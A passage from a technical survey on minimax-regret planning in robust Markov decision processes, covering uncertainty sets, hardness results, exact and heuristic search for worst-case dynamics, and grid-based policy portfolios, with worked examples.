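Schnitzer and colleagues avoid much of this error by using the intervals to constrain the parameters. They pool the data from all transitions with the same formula, compute one confidence interval per formula, and keep only the parameter values that satisfy every interval. In the rover model with two channels, each interval confines (θ₁, θ₂) to a strip of the plane, and the strips overlap in a polygon. If all the intervals are correct, the true parameters lie in the overlap, so the new set has the same 1 − δ guarantee as the intervals but contains fewer dynamics.

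The resulting set is usually coupled, and finding a maximin policy for it is NP-hard in general. The group therefore relaxes the set again. In its most practical relaxation, the group computes the smallest and largest values each formula can take over the overlap and uses them as the endpoints of a new interval, as in the middle row of the table. This lets the provider choose some impossible combinations again, but standard algorithms can solve the relaxed problem.

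In the experiments, the group generated 100,000 runs of each model and computed 99.9% confidence bounds on the value of the truly optimal policy. For a betting game with 50 rounds, the ordinary intervals gave bounds of 14.4 to 65.3 coins on the expected final holding, and the new ones gave 25.8 to 28.7. For the rover model with about a million transitions, the bounds on the probability of success narrowed from 0–0.80 to 0.49–0.52, while computing time rose only from 92 to 115 seconds.

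A cruder relaxation, which keeps only a separate range for each parameter, could give looser bounds than the original intervals. In a model of customer engagement, it raised the upper bound on the expected cost from 49 to 5,422. Much of the benefit of knowing the right parameters therefore depends on preserving the links between them.

### Solving maximin over an uncountable set

An uncountable set is not in itself an obstacle. Robust dynamic programming solves the maximin problem over suitable rectangular sets, such as interval sets, without listing their members. It works backwards from the values of later states:

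$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

As an example of one step of the calculation, suppose the driver reaches a fork and can take the coast road from the earlier example or an inland road that always causes a delay of 1.35 hours. There is no discounting and no further delay after either road. With the interval set, the provider must first give each outcome its minimum probability, (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0), which leaves 0.4 to distribute. It adds 0.2 to "three hours late", the most allowed, and the other 0.2 to "two hours late". This gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), with a mean delay of 1.4 hours, so the planner takes the inland road and records a worst-case value of −1.35 for the fork. With the L1 ball, the coast road's worst-case mean delay is 1.3 hours, so the planner takes the coast road.

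The coast road alone has uncountably many possible distributions, but the provider finds the worst one by ranking four outcomes. The planner then uses the value of the fork in the same calculation for the states before it. If the process can return to earlier states, the algorithm repeats the calculation for every state until the values converge, which discounting guarantees. The model with 200 intervals has 10⁶⁰ corners, but the algorithm examines none of them and needs only 200 small calculations per round.

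The method requires a single member of the admissible set to combine the local worst cases. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that, among convex and compact sets, only rectangular and s-rectangular ones allow dynamic programming to find a policy's worst-case value for every choice of rewards. The central question in their proof is whether one member of the set can be the worst choice at every state simultaneously, whatever the provider's objective at each state.

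Dynamic programming evaluates policies correctly for some coupled sets. In an r-rectangular set, for example, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of shared factors that vary independently, and dynamic programming is correct if the rewards do not depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the worst-case values are then the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so the coupling does not affect the planner's assessment.

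For any other coupled set, the calculation still gives a valid bound, but it solves the problem for the enclosing rectangular set. In the wind model, it would give a worst delay of 1.2 hours instead of 1.

### Why regret does not split up

Regret causes a further difficulty even when the set is rectangular. Take the coin flip at the junction, where the driver needs to cross only one bridge, and suppose each bridge is either certain to be blocked or certain to be clear.

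| *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Delay of the coin flip (hours) | Delay of the best bridge (hours) | Regret (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A provider who wants to maximise delay should always block bridge 1, but one who wants to maximise regret should block it only if bridge 2 is clear. If bridge 2 is already blocked, blocking bridge 1 as well reduces the regret from 0.5 to 0, because the benchmark no longer has a clear road. The regret-maximising choice for bridge 1 therefore depends on bridge 2, even though the admissible set lets the provider choose for each bridge independently.

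Calculating the two sides separately does not solve this, because the two figures can come from different dynamics. The coin flip's worst delay is 1 hour and the benchmark's best delay is 0, so the difference is 1 hour, twice the true maximum regret. Song and Marrero stress that the policy and its benchmark must be evaluated under the same model. They note that robust dynamic programming can check whether a policy meets a fixed target throughout an interval set, but finding dynamics that push regret above a limit is NP-hard.

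### When the true dynamics lie outside the set

A maximum regret applies only to the dynamics in the set. Grand-Clément points out that if the set is built from a random sample, a maximin guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true dynamics. The same is true of regret, so a 95% confidence set gives at least a 95% chance that the policy's regret is no larger than its calculated maximum.

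If the set excludes the true dynamics, the loss can be much larger. Suppose the firm estimates from its records that *q*₁ is between 0 and 0.2 and *q*₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5. "Always bridge 1" then has a maximum regret of zero over this set. If roadworks have since raised *q*₁ to 0.9, its true regret is at least 0.4 hours.

If the set omits the true dynamics but contains a close approximation, the resulting error in the regret guarantee is bounded. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action, and some model in the set is within L1 distance ε of the true dynamics at every state and action. Then the value of any policy differs between the two models by at most γε/(2(1 − γ)²), and so does the best attainable value. The true regret can therefore exceed the calculated maximum by at most γε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.9, which is still substantial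 because no policy can be worth more than 10.

Some errors concern the form of the model. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) considers environments with hidden variables that the simulator leaves out. To the planner, the next state then seems to depend on the history as well as on the current state and action, so widening the intervals around fixed transition probabilities may not be enough. The paper suggests letting the adversary's choices depend on the history. It also warns that an adversary that is too powerful makes the planner prepare for unrealistic environments, while one that is too weak leaves out changes that could occur.

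The method of Schnitzer and colleagues can expose some of these errors. If no parameter values satisfy all the intervals, either the sample was unusual, which has a probability of at most δ, or the assumed formulas are wrong. For example, intervals from 0.6 to 0.7 for both bridges would contradict the wind model, since *q*₁ and *q*₂ would sum to more than 1. The planner can then return to the separate intervals, which do not rely on the formulas.

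Song and Marrero's study of blood-pressure treatment shows how much can depend on accounting for uncertainty. Their method recommends several treatments at each visit. Whichever ones the doctor and patient choose, it limits the total loss relative to the best policy for the patient's true model. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, it could guarantee a choice of treatments for 93.6% of 32.0 million adults. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, the recommendations met the limit for only 0.2%.

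## Finding the worst dynamics for a given policy

Suppose the planner has described the admissible set and proposed a policy π. The policy's maximum regret is the answer to the environment provider's optimisation problem:

$$\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;\big[V_u^{*}-V_u^{\pi}\big].$$

Only the dynamics *u* are unknown here. Finding them is difficult because *V*ᵤ^* depends on the best policy for *u*, and that policy changes as the provider changes *u*.

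### Searching over benchmarks and dynamics together

Since some deterministic policy without memory is always optimal for known dynamics, *V*ᵤ^* is the largest of finitely many values *V*ᵤ^π′. The provider can therefore carry out the two maximisations in either order:

$$\max_{u}\,\big[V_u^{*}-V_u^{\pi}\big]=\max_{\pi'}\;\max_{u}\;\big[V_u^{\pi'}-V_u^{\pi}\big].$$

On the right-hand side, the provider picks a benchmark policy π′ and then looks for the dynamics under which π′ beats π by the most. A badly chosen benchmark cannot overstate the regret, because no policy has a value above *V*ᵤ^* under *u*.

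Suppose the delivery driver chooses each of the three routes with probability one third. The expected delay is 0.4*q*₀ + *q*₁/3 + *q*₂/3, and the regret against a benchmark is this value minus the benchmark's expected delay.

| Benchmark | Driver's delay minus the benchmark's | Worst (*q*₀, *q*₁, *q*₂) | Difference (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct road | −0.8*q*₀ + *q*₁/3 + *q*₂/3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0.67 |
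| bridge 1 | 0.4*q*₀ − 2*q*₁/3 + *q*₂/3 | (1, 0, 1) | 0.73 |
| bridge 2 | 0.4*q*₀ + *q*₁/3 − 2*q*₂/3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.73 |

In each row, the provider sets a probability to 1 if its coefficient is positive and to 0 if negative. The mixture's maximum regret is therefore 0.73 hours, or 44 minutes.

Three benchmark policies are easy to try in turn, but the number of policies grows quickly with the size of the model. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues test their methods on a model of a drone flying through wind. The smallest version has 98 states and 7⁹⁵ (about 10⁸⁰) deterministic policies.

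### Leaving out benchmarks that are never best

Many of these policies may be irrelevant. If the driver knew that *q*₀ was at least 0.9, the direct road would have an expected delay of at least 1.08 hours, and neither bridge can cause a delay of more than 1 hour. The direct road would never be the best route, so the provider would not need it as a benchmark.

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) develop this idea for problems with known dynamics and uncertain rewards. They call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one admissible reward function. Regret is measured against a policy that is optimal for whichever rewards the provider picks, so the provider's benchmark must be nondominated.

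When the dynamics are known, it is also easy to find the worst rewards for each benchmark. A policy determines how often, with discounting, the planner takes each action in each state. If the vector **f** holds these frequencies and **r** holds the rewards, the policy's value is **f**·**r**. For a benchmark with frequencies **g**, the provider maximises (**g** − **f**)·**r** subject to the linear limits on **r**. Standard software solves this small linear program quickly.

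The number of nondominated policies depends mostly on how many reward parameters are uncertain. In random MDPs whose rewards depended on two attributes of the state, Regan and Boutilier found an average of 3.5 nondominated policies with 4 states and 11.3 with 64 states. When they kept 64 states and raised the number of reward parameters from 2 to 8, the average rose from 2 to about 6,100, and the time needed to find them all rose from one second to 22 hours.

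A provider who uses only part of the list may miss the best benchmark, so the result is a lower bound on the maximum regret. The error is at most the largest gap, over all admissible rewards, between the true best value and the best value any policy on the shortened list achieves. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, by Regan and Boutilier, gives an algorithm that tracks this gap as it builds the list. The algorithm divides the possible rewards into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within a region the gap is convex, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm finds the corner with the largest gap and adds the optimal policy for the rewards there. In tests on random MDPs, 500 policies brought the gap below 1% of its initial value.

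The definition of a nondominated policy still applies when the dynamics are uncertain, and the provider can still ignore dominated policies. But a policy's value is no longer linear in the unknowns, so linear programs can't in general find the nondominated policies or the worst case for each benchmark. The delivery problem is an exception because each route involves only one possible blockage.

### When checking the corners is enough

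For any mixture of the three routes, regret is a convex function of (*q*₀, *q*₁, *q*₂). The expected delay is linear, and subtracting the smallest of three linear functions means adding the largest of their negatives, which is convex. A convex function on a line segment is largest at an endpoint, so regret reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner. Checking the eight corners is therefore enough to find the worst dynamics. For the equal mixture, the regret is 0 with every road clear, 0.33 or 0.4 with one blocked, 0.67 or 0.73 with two blocked, and 0.07 with all three blocked.

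Checking the corners can be enough even when regret is not convex. Suppose a driver always uses bridge 1 and waits an hour if it is blocked. A better plan is to turn round and try bridge 2, which saves the hour if bridge 2 is clear. If the bridges are blocked independently with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the regret is *q*₁(1 − *q*₂) hours. This function is not convex, but it is linear in each probability when the other is fixed. The provider can therefore move first *q*₁ and then *q*₂ to whichever end of its range gives more regret, reaching a corner without reducing the regret. The worst corner is (1, 0), with a regret of 1 hour.

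Engelen and colleagues prove a general version of this for rectangular sets in which the distributions at each state-action pair form a polytope. Given a policy and a benchmark, it is enough to check the corners of these polytopes if neither the policy nor the benchmark can return to an uncertain state-action pair that both use. The proof varies the probabilities at one pair and holds all the others fixed.

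If both policies use the choice, each policy's value is linear in the choice's transition probabilities, because neither policy returns to the choice and so these probabilities don't affect the chance of reaching it or the values of the states that follow. The difference between the two values is therefore also linear, and it is largest at a corner of the set of allowed probabilities. If only one policy uses the choice, that policy may return to it many times, so its value is a ratio of two linear functions, while the other policy's value is constant. Along any line segment, such a ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant, so the difference is again largest at a corner.

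The argument requires that the provider can change one choice at a time. Suppose instead that wind strength determines both blockage probabilities, so that *q*₁ = *q*₂ = θ. The regret of the driver who waits at bridge 1 is then θ(1 − θ) hours. This is zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1 but reaches its maximum of a quarter of an hour at θ = 0.5, so checking only the two ends would miss the maximum.

### A worst case between the corners

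Even in a rectangular set, the worst dynamics can lie between the corners if a policy can revisit an uncertain choice. Engelen and colleagues show this with a small abstract model, which can be pictured as a courier ringing at a customer's door. With probability *x* nobody answers; otherwise the delivery is worth 2. Each step halves the value of later rewards (γ = 1/2).

After an unanswered ring, the courier can give up, which is worth nothing, or walk round the block and ring again. Let *V*₁ be the value of always trying again, measured just before ringing. The ring takes one step. With probability 1 − *x* it leads to the delivery, and with probability *x* to the walk, which takes another step and brings the courier back to the door. Therefore

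$$V_1=\tfrac12\Big[(1-x)\cdot 2+x\cdot\tfrac12 V_1\Big]=(1-x)+\tfrac{x}{4}V_1,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_1=\frac{4(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

Giving up after one attempt is worth *V*₂ = 1 − *x*. Trying again is at least as good for every *x*, so the regret of giving up is

$$V_1-V_2=(1-x)\Big[\frac{4}{4-x}-1\Big]=\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

At *x* = 0 the customer always answers, and both policies are worth 1. At *x* = 1 the customer never answers, and both are worth nothing. A check of the two corners would therefore report a maximum regret of zero. Between them, persistence pays. The derivative of the regret is

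$$\frac{(1-2x)(4-x)+x(1-x)}{(4-x)^2}=\frac{x^2-8x+4}{(4-x)^2},$$

which is zero in the interval only at *x* = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.536. The regret there is 7 − 4√3, or about 0.072.

This cannot happen when changing a parameter always moves the objective in the same direction. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), a survey of methods for choosing unknown probabilities, notes that such monotonic effects are common when the objective is the probability of reaching a goal, and that the optimum is then at a corner and simple hill climbing works especially well. In the courier's problem, both values fall steadily as *x* rises, but regret is the gap between them, which widens and then narrows because *V*₂ falls faster at first and *V*₁ falls faster later.

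### How hard the problem is in general

Engelen and colleagues also classify the difficulty of the provider's problem, posed as the yes-or-no question of whether the maximum regret of π is at most *t*. Where the corners are enough, the evidence for a "no" is a corner and a benchmark that beats π there by more than *t*, which can be checked quickly by evaluating the two policies. The class coNP consists of the problems for which every "no" has short evidence that can be checked quickly. A problem is coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP, including deciding whether a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case of a coNP-hard problem in polynomial time.

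When the worst dynamics lie between the corners, they may be irrational numbers such as 4 − 2√3, and short evidence may not exist. The relevant complexity classes are then ∃ℝ and ∀ℝ, which come from the theory of the reals. ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and ∀ℝ contains those that reduce to asking whether a condition of this kind holds for all real values of its variables. *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021) says that ∃ℝ-hard problems are as hard as finding the roots of a polynomial in several variables.

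∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE, and *Some structural complexity results for $\exists\mathbb R$* (2025) describes its exact position as wide open. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer and Cardinal, 2024) catalogues many other problems of this difficulty, especially in computational geometry, graph drawing and game theory.

The equations for a policy's value are polynomial in the transition probabilities and the values, so "the regret is at most *t* for all dynamics" can be written as a universally quantified statement over the real numbers. The planner's problem is to decide whether any policy satisfies this statement. This puts an existential quantifier over policies before the universal one, which places the problem in the class ∃∀ℝ.

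| Question | Rectangular set | General polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Is the maximum regret of a given policy at most *t*? | coNP-hard and at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number; in ∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Does some policy have a maximum regret of at most *t*? | NP-hard, coNP-hard and at least as hard as comparing two sums of square roots; in ∃∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-hard; in ∃∀ℝ |

"Complete" means the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The policies here may randomise but have no memory. The square roots come from loops like the courier's. Each loop can contribute one square root to the maximum regret, and in a model with many separate loops these roots add up.

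The contrast with maximin is sharpest for rectangular uncertainty sets. Robust dynamic programming can compute a policy's worst-case value on these sets, but computing its maximum regret is already hard. For general polytopes, even one policy's worst-case value is NP-hard to compute, according to a proof cited by Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*.

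### Turning a logic puzzle into a regret problem

The coNP-hardness proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which needs at least one true term. Engelen and colleagues build a model in which the provider's choices encode truth values for the variables. A variable may occur in several clauses, and the provider sets each occurrence separately, so the set is rectangular. The provider can therefore break the rules of a valid assignment by making a variable true in one clause and false in another.

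Two policies check these settings. The clause policy goes through the formula and receives 1 if every clause has a true term. The consistency policy picks one of the *n* variables at random and receives −1 if all occurrences of that variable agree. The clause policy's value minus the consistency policy's value is the fraction of variables that are consistent, plus 1 if every clause has a true term.

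If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the provider can use it everywhere and make the difference equal to 2. If there is none, the provider has to fail some clause or make some variable inconsistent, so the difference is at most 2 − 1/*n*. For example, the formula "*x*, and not *x*" has one variable and no satisfying assignment. The provider can either satisfy both clauses by making *x* true in one and false in the other, or keep *x* consistent and fail a clause. The difference is 1 in both cases. Intermediate probabilities do not help, because neither policy visits the same choice twice, so the difference reaches its maximum at a corner.

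The group turns this difference into a regret by adding a bonus that only the clause policy receives. The bonus is large enough to make the clause policy optimal under all dynamics, so regret is always measured against that policy. The maximum regret of the consistency policy is then the maximum difference plus a known constant. An algorithm that could decide whether this regret was below a suitable threshold could also decide whether the formula was unsatisfiable.

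The earlier hardness result of Petrik and colleagues also covered this comparison of two policies. According to Engelen and colleagues, however, its proof worked only under a restriction on the policies, which the new proof removes.

The problem is harder still in a general polytope, because the provider's choices can be linked. The probability that a chain of uncertain steps succeeds is the product of the steps' individual probabilities. If the same unknown can govern steps in several chains, a model's value can equal any given polynomial. A planner who takes a safe payoff of zero instead of entering such a model has a maximum regret of zero exactly when the polynomial is never positive.

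### What the hardness results leave open

These results concern algorithms that must be correct for every model, including models built to encode logic puzzles. A particular model may have only a few benchmarks worth considering, or few enough uncertain probabilities that checking every corner is feasible. The logic reduction also distinguishes only between 2 and 2 − 1/*n*, so it does not rule out a fast approximation with a larger error.

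If the set is rectangular and the policy and the benchmark share no uncertain choice, the provider can make the benchmark as good as possible and the policy as bad as possible in two separate calculations. Engelen and colleagues note that both take polynomial time. For example, when the driver always uses bridge 1 and the benchmark is bridge 2, the worst case is the largest *q*₁ minus the smallest *q*₂. For harder models, the same group used a grid of dynamics to obtain portfolios of policies with low estimated regret.

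### Mixed-integer programs

The policy's regret under any dynamics that a search finds is a lower bound on its maximum regret, since the provider could choose those dynamics. An exact method must also prove that no other dynamics give higher regret.

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier formulated the provider's problem for uncertain rewards as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state and action, a variable equal to 0 or 1 indicates whether the benchmark takes that action. Linear constraints tie the benchmark's value at the state to the value of the chosen action, and a large constant switches off the constraints for the other actions. The solver chooses the rewards and the benchmark together, and the answer is exact if it runs to completion.

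The drawback is that this program needs a 0–1 variable for each state-action pair. Regan and Boutilier later compared it with solving one small linear program per nondominated policy. On random MDPs with 3 to 7 states and five actions, the small programs cut the total time for finding a minimax-regret policy roughly tenfold, excluding the time to find the nondominated policies.

Letting the 0–1 variables take fractional values is faster. The solver's value for the benchmark is then unreliable, but the rewards it returns are still admissible, so computing the regret under those rewards gives a valid lower bound on the maximum regret. Regan and Boutilier found that this bound was close to the maximum in practice.

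Uncertain dynamics introduce products of unknown probabilities and unknown values, which a linear program cannot handle directly. If the corners are enough, the solver can use 0–1 variables to select a corner for each state and action. It then needs only products *z* = *bv*, where *b* is 0 or 1 and *v* lies between 0 and a known bound *M*. Four linear inequalities express such a product exactly:

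$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\le v,\qquad z\le Mb,\qquad z\ge v-M(1-b).$$

Ahmed and colleagues use the same technique to multiply a deterministic policy by its value. If the worst dynamics are not at a corner, a program restricted to corners returns only a lower bound on the maximum regret. That bound would be zero for the courier who gives up.

### Gradient ascent with restarts

A search that changes the probabilities gradually can find worst cases between the corners. It starts from some admissible dynamics, computes how regret responds to a small change in each parameter, and steps in the direction that increases regret fastest. If the step leaves the admissible set, the search moves back to the nearest point in it.

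The values of a fixed policy satisfy a linear system *V* = *AV* + *b*, where *A* holds the discounted transition probabilities and *b* the expected rewards. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, describe how differentiating this system gives the exact gradient:

$$\partial V=(I-A)^{-1}\big[(\partial A)V+\partial b\big].$$

For the courier who keeps trying, *A* = *x*/4 and *b* = 1 − *x*. At *x* = 0.5, *V*₁ is about 0.571 and the formula gives a slope of about −0.980. The slope of *V*₂ is −1, so the regret of giving up has a slope of about 0.020, and the search increases *x* towards 0.536.

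Solving the linear system requires the whole transition matrix, which may not fit in memory for a large model. Gall and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from simulated runs. For each run, they multiply the final reward by the sum of the derivatives of the log transition probabilities along it. The average over runs is an unbiased estimate of the gradient, provided that runs end with probability 1 and some regularity conditions hold. This method handled far larger models than the linear-system method could. Symbolic methods can guarantee a global optimum, but according to the same paper they rarely scale beyond dozens of parameters.

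Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the maximum regret. Suppose the policy is the equal mixture of delivery routes and the search starts at (0.2, 0.6, 0.6), where the direct road is the best route. Regret rises as *q*₀ falls and the other two probabilities rise, so the search ends at (0, 1, 1) with a regret of 0.67. Every small move away from that corner reduces regret, although the true maximum is 0.73. A restart from (0.8, 0.6, 0.3), where bridge 2 is best, reaches that maximum at (1, 1, 0).

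Li and colleagues compute a policy's worst-case value over a coupled set by adding random noise to the search steps. The noise lets the search escape local optima, and they prove that it reaches the global optimum, but the method is slow. Their result covers worst-case value, which, unlike regret, has no benchmark that changes with the dynamics.

### Alternating between benchmark and dynamics

Another search alternates between the two parts of the provider's choice. It computes the best policy for the current dynamics, finds the dynamics that are worst for π with that policy as the benchmark, and repeats. No step reduces the regret, and the search stops when neither part changes. For uncertain rewards, Regan and Boutilier point out that alternating replaces a quadratic problem with a sequence of linear programs. For uncertain dynamics, computing the best policy is still easy, but finding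 the worst dynamics for a fixed benchmark can be coNP-hard, so that step may have to be approximate.

Alternating can get stuck in the same place as gradient ascent. If the first benchmark for the equal mixture is the direct road, the worst dynamics are (0, 1, 1), and the best route for those dynamics is again the direct road. The search stops at 0.67 hours, four minutes short of the true maximum. Starting from either bridge finds the true maximum, and in this problem the driver can try all three starting routes.

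In a large model, restarting the search from many benchmarks or dynamics makes it less likely to miss the worst case, but the regret it finds is still only a lower bound on the policy's maximum regret. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) likewise notes that, in models with unknown parameters, finding values that push an expected reward above a threshold is easier than showing that none exist.

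## Choosing a finite subset in advance: grids and samples

Finding the worst dynamics in the whole admissible set is hard even for one policy, and a planner has many policies to compare. A common workaround is to choose a finite list of dynamics in advance and look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that list. The provider's problem is then easy, because the planner can compute the regret under each listed model in turn. However, it is hard to know how the resulting policy performs under dynamics that are not on the list.

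### Bounds from a subset

Let *R*(π, *u*) be the regret of policy π under dynamics *u*, let *F* be the finite subset, and let π_F be a policy with the smallest maximum regret on *F*. Then

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{u\in F}R(\pi,u)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\sup_{u\in\mathcal U}R(\pi,u)\;\le\;\sup_{u\in\mathcal U}R(\pi_F,u).$$

The first inequality holds because *F* is a subset of 𝒰, so no policy has a larger maximum regret on *F* than on 𝒰. The second holds because π_F is one of the policies the planner could use against all of 𝒰. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar, 2019) proves the first inequality for minimax problems in general. Lutz and colleagues use it to prune their search, since adding models to a list cannot reduce its minimax regret.

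Suppose the driver with three routes lists only two models. In each, the direct road and a different one of the two bridges are certain to be blocked. A coin flip between the bridges has a regret of 0.5 hours under each model, and no other mixture does better on both. But if both bridges are blocked and the direct road is clear, the coin flip has a regret of 1 hour. The minimax regret for the whole set therefore lies between 0.5 and 1 hour.

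If the driver adds that third model to the list, the best mixture takes the direct road with probability 5/17 and each bridge with probability 6/17. Its regret is 12/17 of an hour, or about 42 minutes, under all three models. Its regret is no higher at any other corner of the cube, and in this problem the maximum over the cube is always reached at a corner. The lower and upper bounds are now equal, so a list of three models gives the exact minimax regret for an uncountable set.

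*On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) makes the same point for sampled optimisation problems in general. If the solution for the sample also satisfies every constraint that the sample left out, it is optimal for the full problem. To apply this to regret, the planner has to know the maximum regret of π_F on the whole set, which again requires the hard search.

The lower bound can be useful without that search. Song and Marrero use finite lists to show that a loss limit cannot be met. If every deterministic policy exceeds the limit under at least one listed model, no recommendation can meet it under every model in the full set.

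### The grid guarantee

A grid limits the gap between the two ends of the inequality, because the earlier bound limits how far values can differ between similar dynamics. The inequality alone does not limit this gap. As before, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action, so every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The bound compares two models, *P* and *P*′, whose transition distributions are within L1 distance ε of each other at every state and action.

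Consider a single step first. Replacing *P* with *P*′ moves at most ε/2 of probability from some next states to others, because whatever one state gains another must lose. Moving that much probability changes the expected value of the next state by at most ε/2 times 1/(1 − γ). The next state is one step away, so the effect on the current value is at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The policy may suffer an error of this size at every step, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most 1/(1 − γ) times as large:

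$$\big|V_P^{\pi}-V_{P'}^{\pi}\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same bound applies to the best attainable value, so regret changes by at most γε/(1 − γ)². If every admissible model is within ε of some grid point, the maximum regret of π_F on the whole set exceeds its maximum on the grid by at most that amount. If the grid points are also admissible, the minimax regret on the whole set lies between π_F's maximum regret on the grid and that maximum plus γε/(1 − γ)².

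Suppose that γ = 0.9, so values run up to 10, and the error must be at most 0.1. Then ε can be at most 0.1 × 0.01/0.9, or about 0.0011. If an action has two possible outcomes, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, changing *p* by *h* changes the distribution by 2*h* in L1 distance. Each grid point therefore covers an interval of *p* of width ε, and covering the range from 0 to 1 takes about 900 points.

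With *d* unknown probabilities, the grid needs about 900^*d* points, which is 810,000 for two unknowns, 729 million for three, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for six, as in the larger Mars rover model. Longer horizons require a finer grid. With γ = 0.99 and the error still 1% of the largest possible value, each unknown needs 9,900 points instead of 900.

These numbers are sufficient but often far larger than necessary, because the derivation assumes that the error has its worst possible effect at every step. For the driver, two points per unknown give the exact answer. For the courier who gives up after one unanswered ring, a grid of 0, 0.5 and 1 gives a maximum regret of 0.0714, and the true maximum is 0.0718. But a planner who uses a coarse grid because it worked on a similar problem loses the guarantee.

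Song and Marrero divide the range of the unknown parameters into cells. For a proposed policy, they compute an upper bound on the loss in each cell, using intervals that contain every reward and transition probability that occurs there. If the cells cover the whole range, the largest of these bounds holds for every model. Where a bound is too loose, they split the cell and compute new bounds for the parts. Cells with satisfactory bounds can stay large, so this method can use fewer cells than a uniform grid, which has to be equally fine everywhere.

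Comparing two actions under the same parameter values gives tighter bounds than comparing the best case for one with the worst case for the other. In one example with a shared uncertain reward, this reduced the bound from about 0.21 to the true loss of 0.01. The number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

### One policy for each cell

A coarse grid can also supply candidate policies. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen and colleagues prepare a portfolio of policies. Like Lutz and colleagues, they assume that the planner later uses the best one for the true dynamics, so a portfolio's regret is that of its best member.

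Their introductory example is an actuator with an unknown slip level *p* between 0 and 1. The planner chooses a calibration *c* from 0, 1/8, 2/8, …, 1, and the actuator succeeds with probability 1 − (*p* − *c*)². A planner who prepares only *c* = 1/2 has a maximum regret of 1/4, reached when *p* is 0 or 1. Preparing 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and adding 1/4 and 3/4 reduces it to 1/64. Each time the spacing halves, the maximum regret falls by a factor of four, because the loss is the square of the calibration error. The general grid guarantee falls only by a factor of two.

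The group then tested portfolios on a data-centre model and three sizes of the drone model, each with two unknown parameters. For the drone, these are the chance at each step that wind pushes it sideways (up to 0.25) and the chance that it loses height (up to 0.2). For the data centre, they are how well the cooling works and how strongly the workload and surroundings counteract it.

Engelen and colleagues divided the range of each parameter into 10 bins, which gave 100 cells, and computed the best policy for the midpoint of each cell. They then scored every policy on every cell by subtracting a worst-case value for the policy in that cell from the best value at the midpoint. Each policy's 100 scores form a profile of where it does well and badly. They used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group policies with similar profiles, and kept the policy nearest the centre of each cluster.

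To evaluate a portfolio, they drew 1,000 parameter settings uniformly at random, computed the regret of the portfolio's best member under each setting, and recorded the largest regret. The table gives averages over three repetitions.

| Model | States | One policy | Two policies | Ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small drone | 98 | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| medium drone | 358 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
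| large drone | 1,813 | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| data centre | 330 | 14.28 | 3.86 | 0.80 |

The drone earns a reward of 1 for landing, so its regret is a loss in the discounted probability of landing. Values in the data-centre model can be as large as 2,080, so the last row is on a different scale. In all four models, adding the second policy reduced regret the most, as it did in the experiments of Lutz and colleagues. Building the portfolios took between 44 seconds and 46 minutes.

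The group acknowledges that the true maximum regrets may be higher, because 1,000 random draws can miss the worst dynamics. The grid guarantee is too loose to rule this out. Each drone cell extends 0.0125 either side of its midpoint for wind and 0.01 for loss of height, which allows an L1 distance of up to 0.045. With the drone's discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee allows regret to change by about 445 within a cell, but the drone's regret can never exceed 1. A tighter version, which uses the fact that no value exceeds 1, still allows a change of about 4.5, so the random test is the only evidence for these portfolios.

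The figures for one policy are not minimax regrets either, because K-means finds typical profiles and does not minimise the largest regret. On the small drone model, at least one of the 100 candidates scored no worse than 0.039 on every cell, but the policy that clustering selected had a regret of 0.053 in the random test. The two measures differ slightly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Portfolio regret also leaves out the effort of finding which member is best. The group measured this separately by letting an algorithm try out the policies in an environment with hidden parameters. With ten policies for the data centre, the algorithm had identified the best one after 10,000 trials in only about half of the 90 runs, but the policies it recommended were almost as good.

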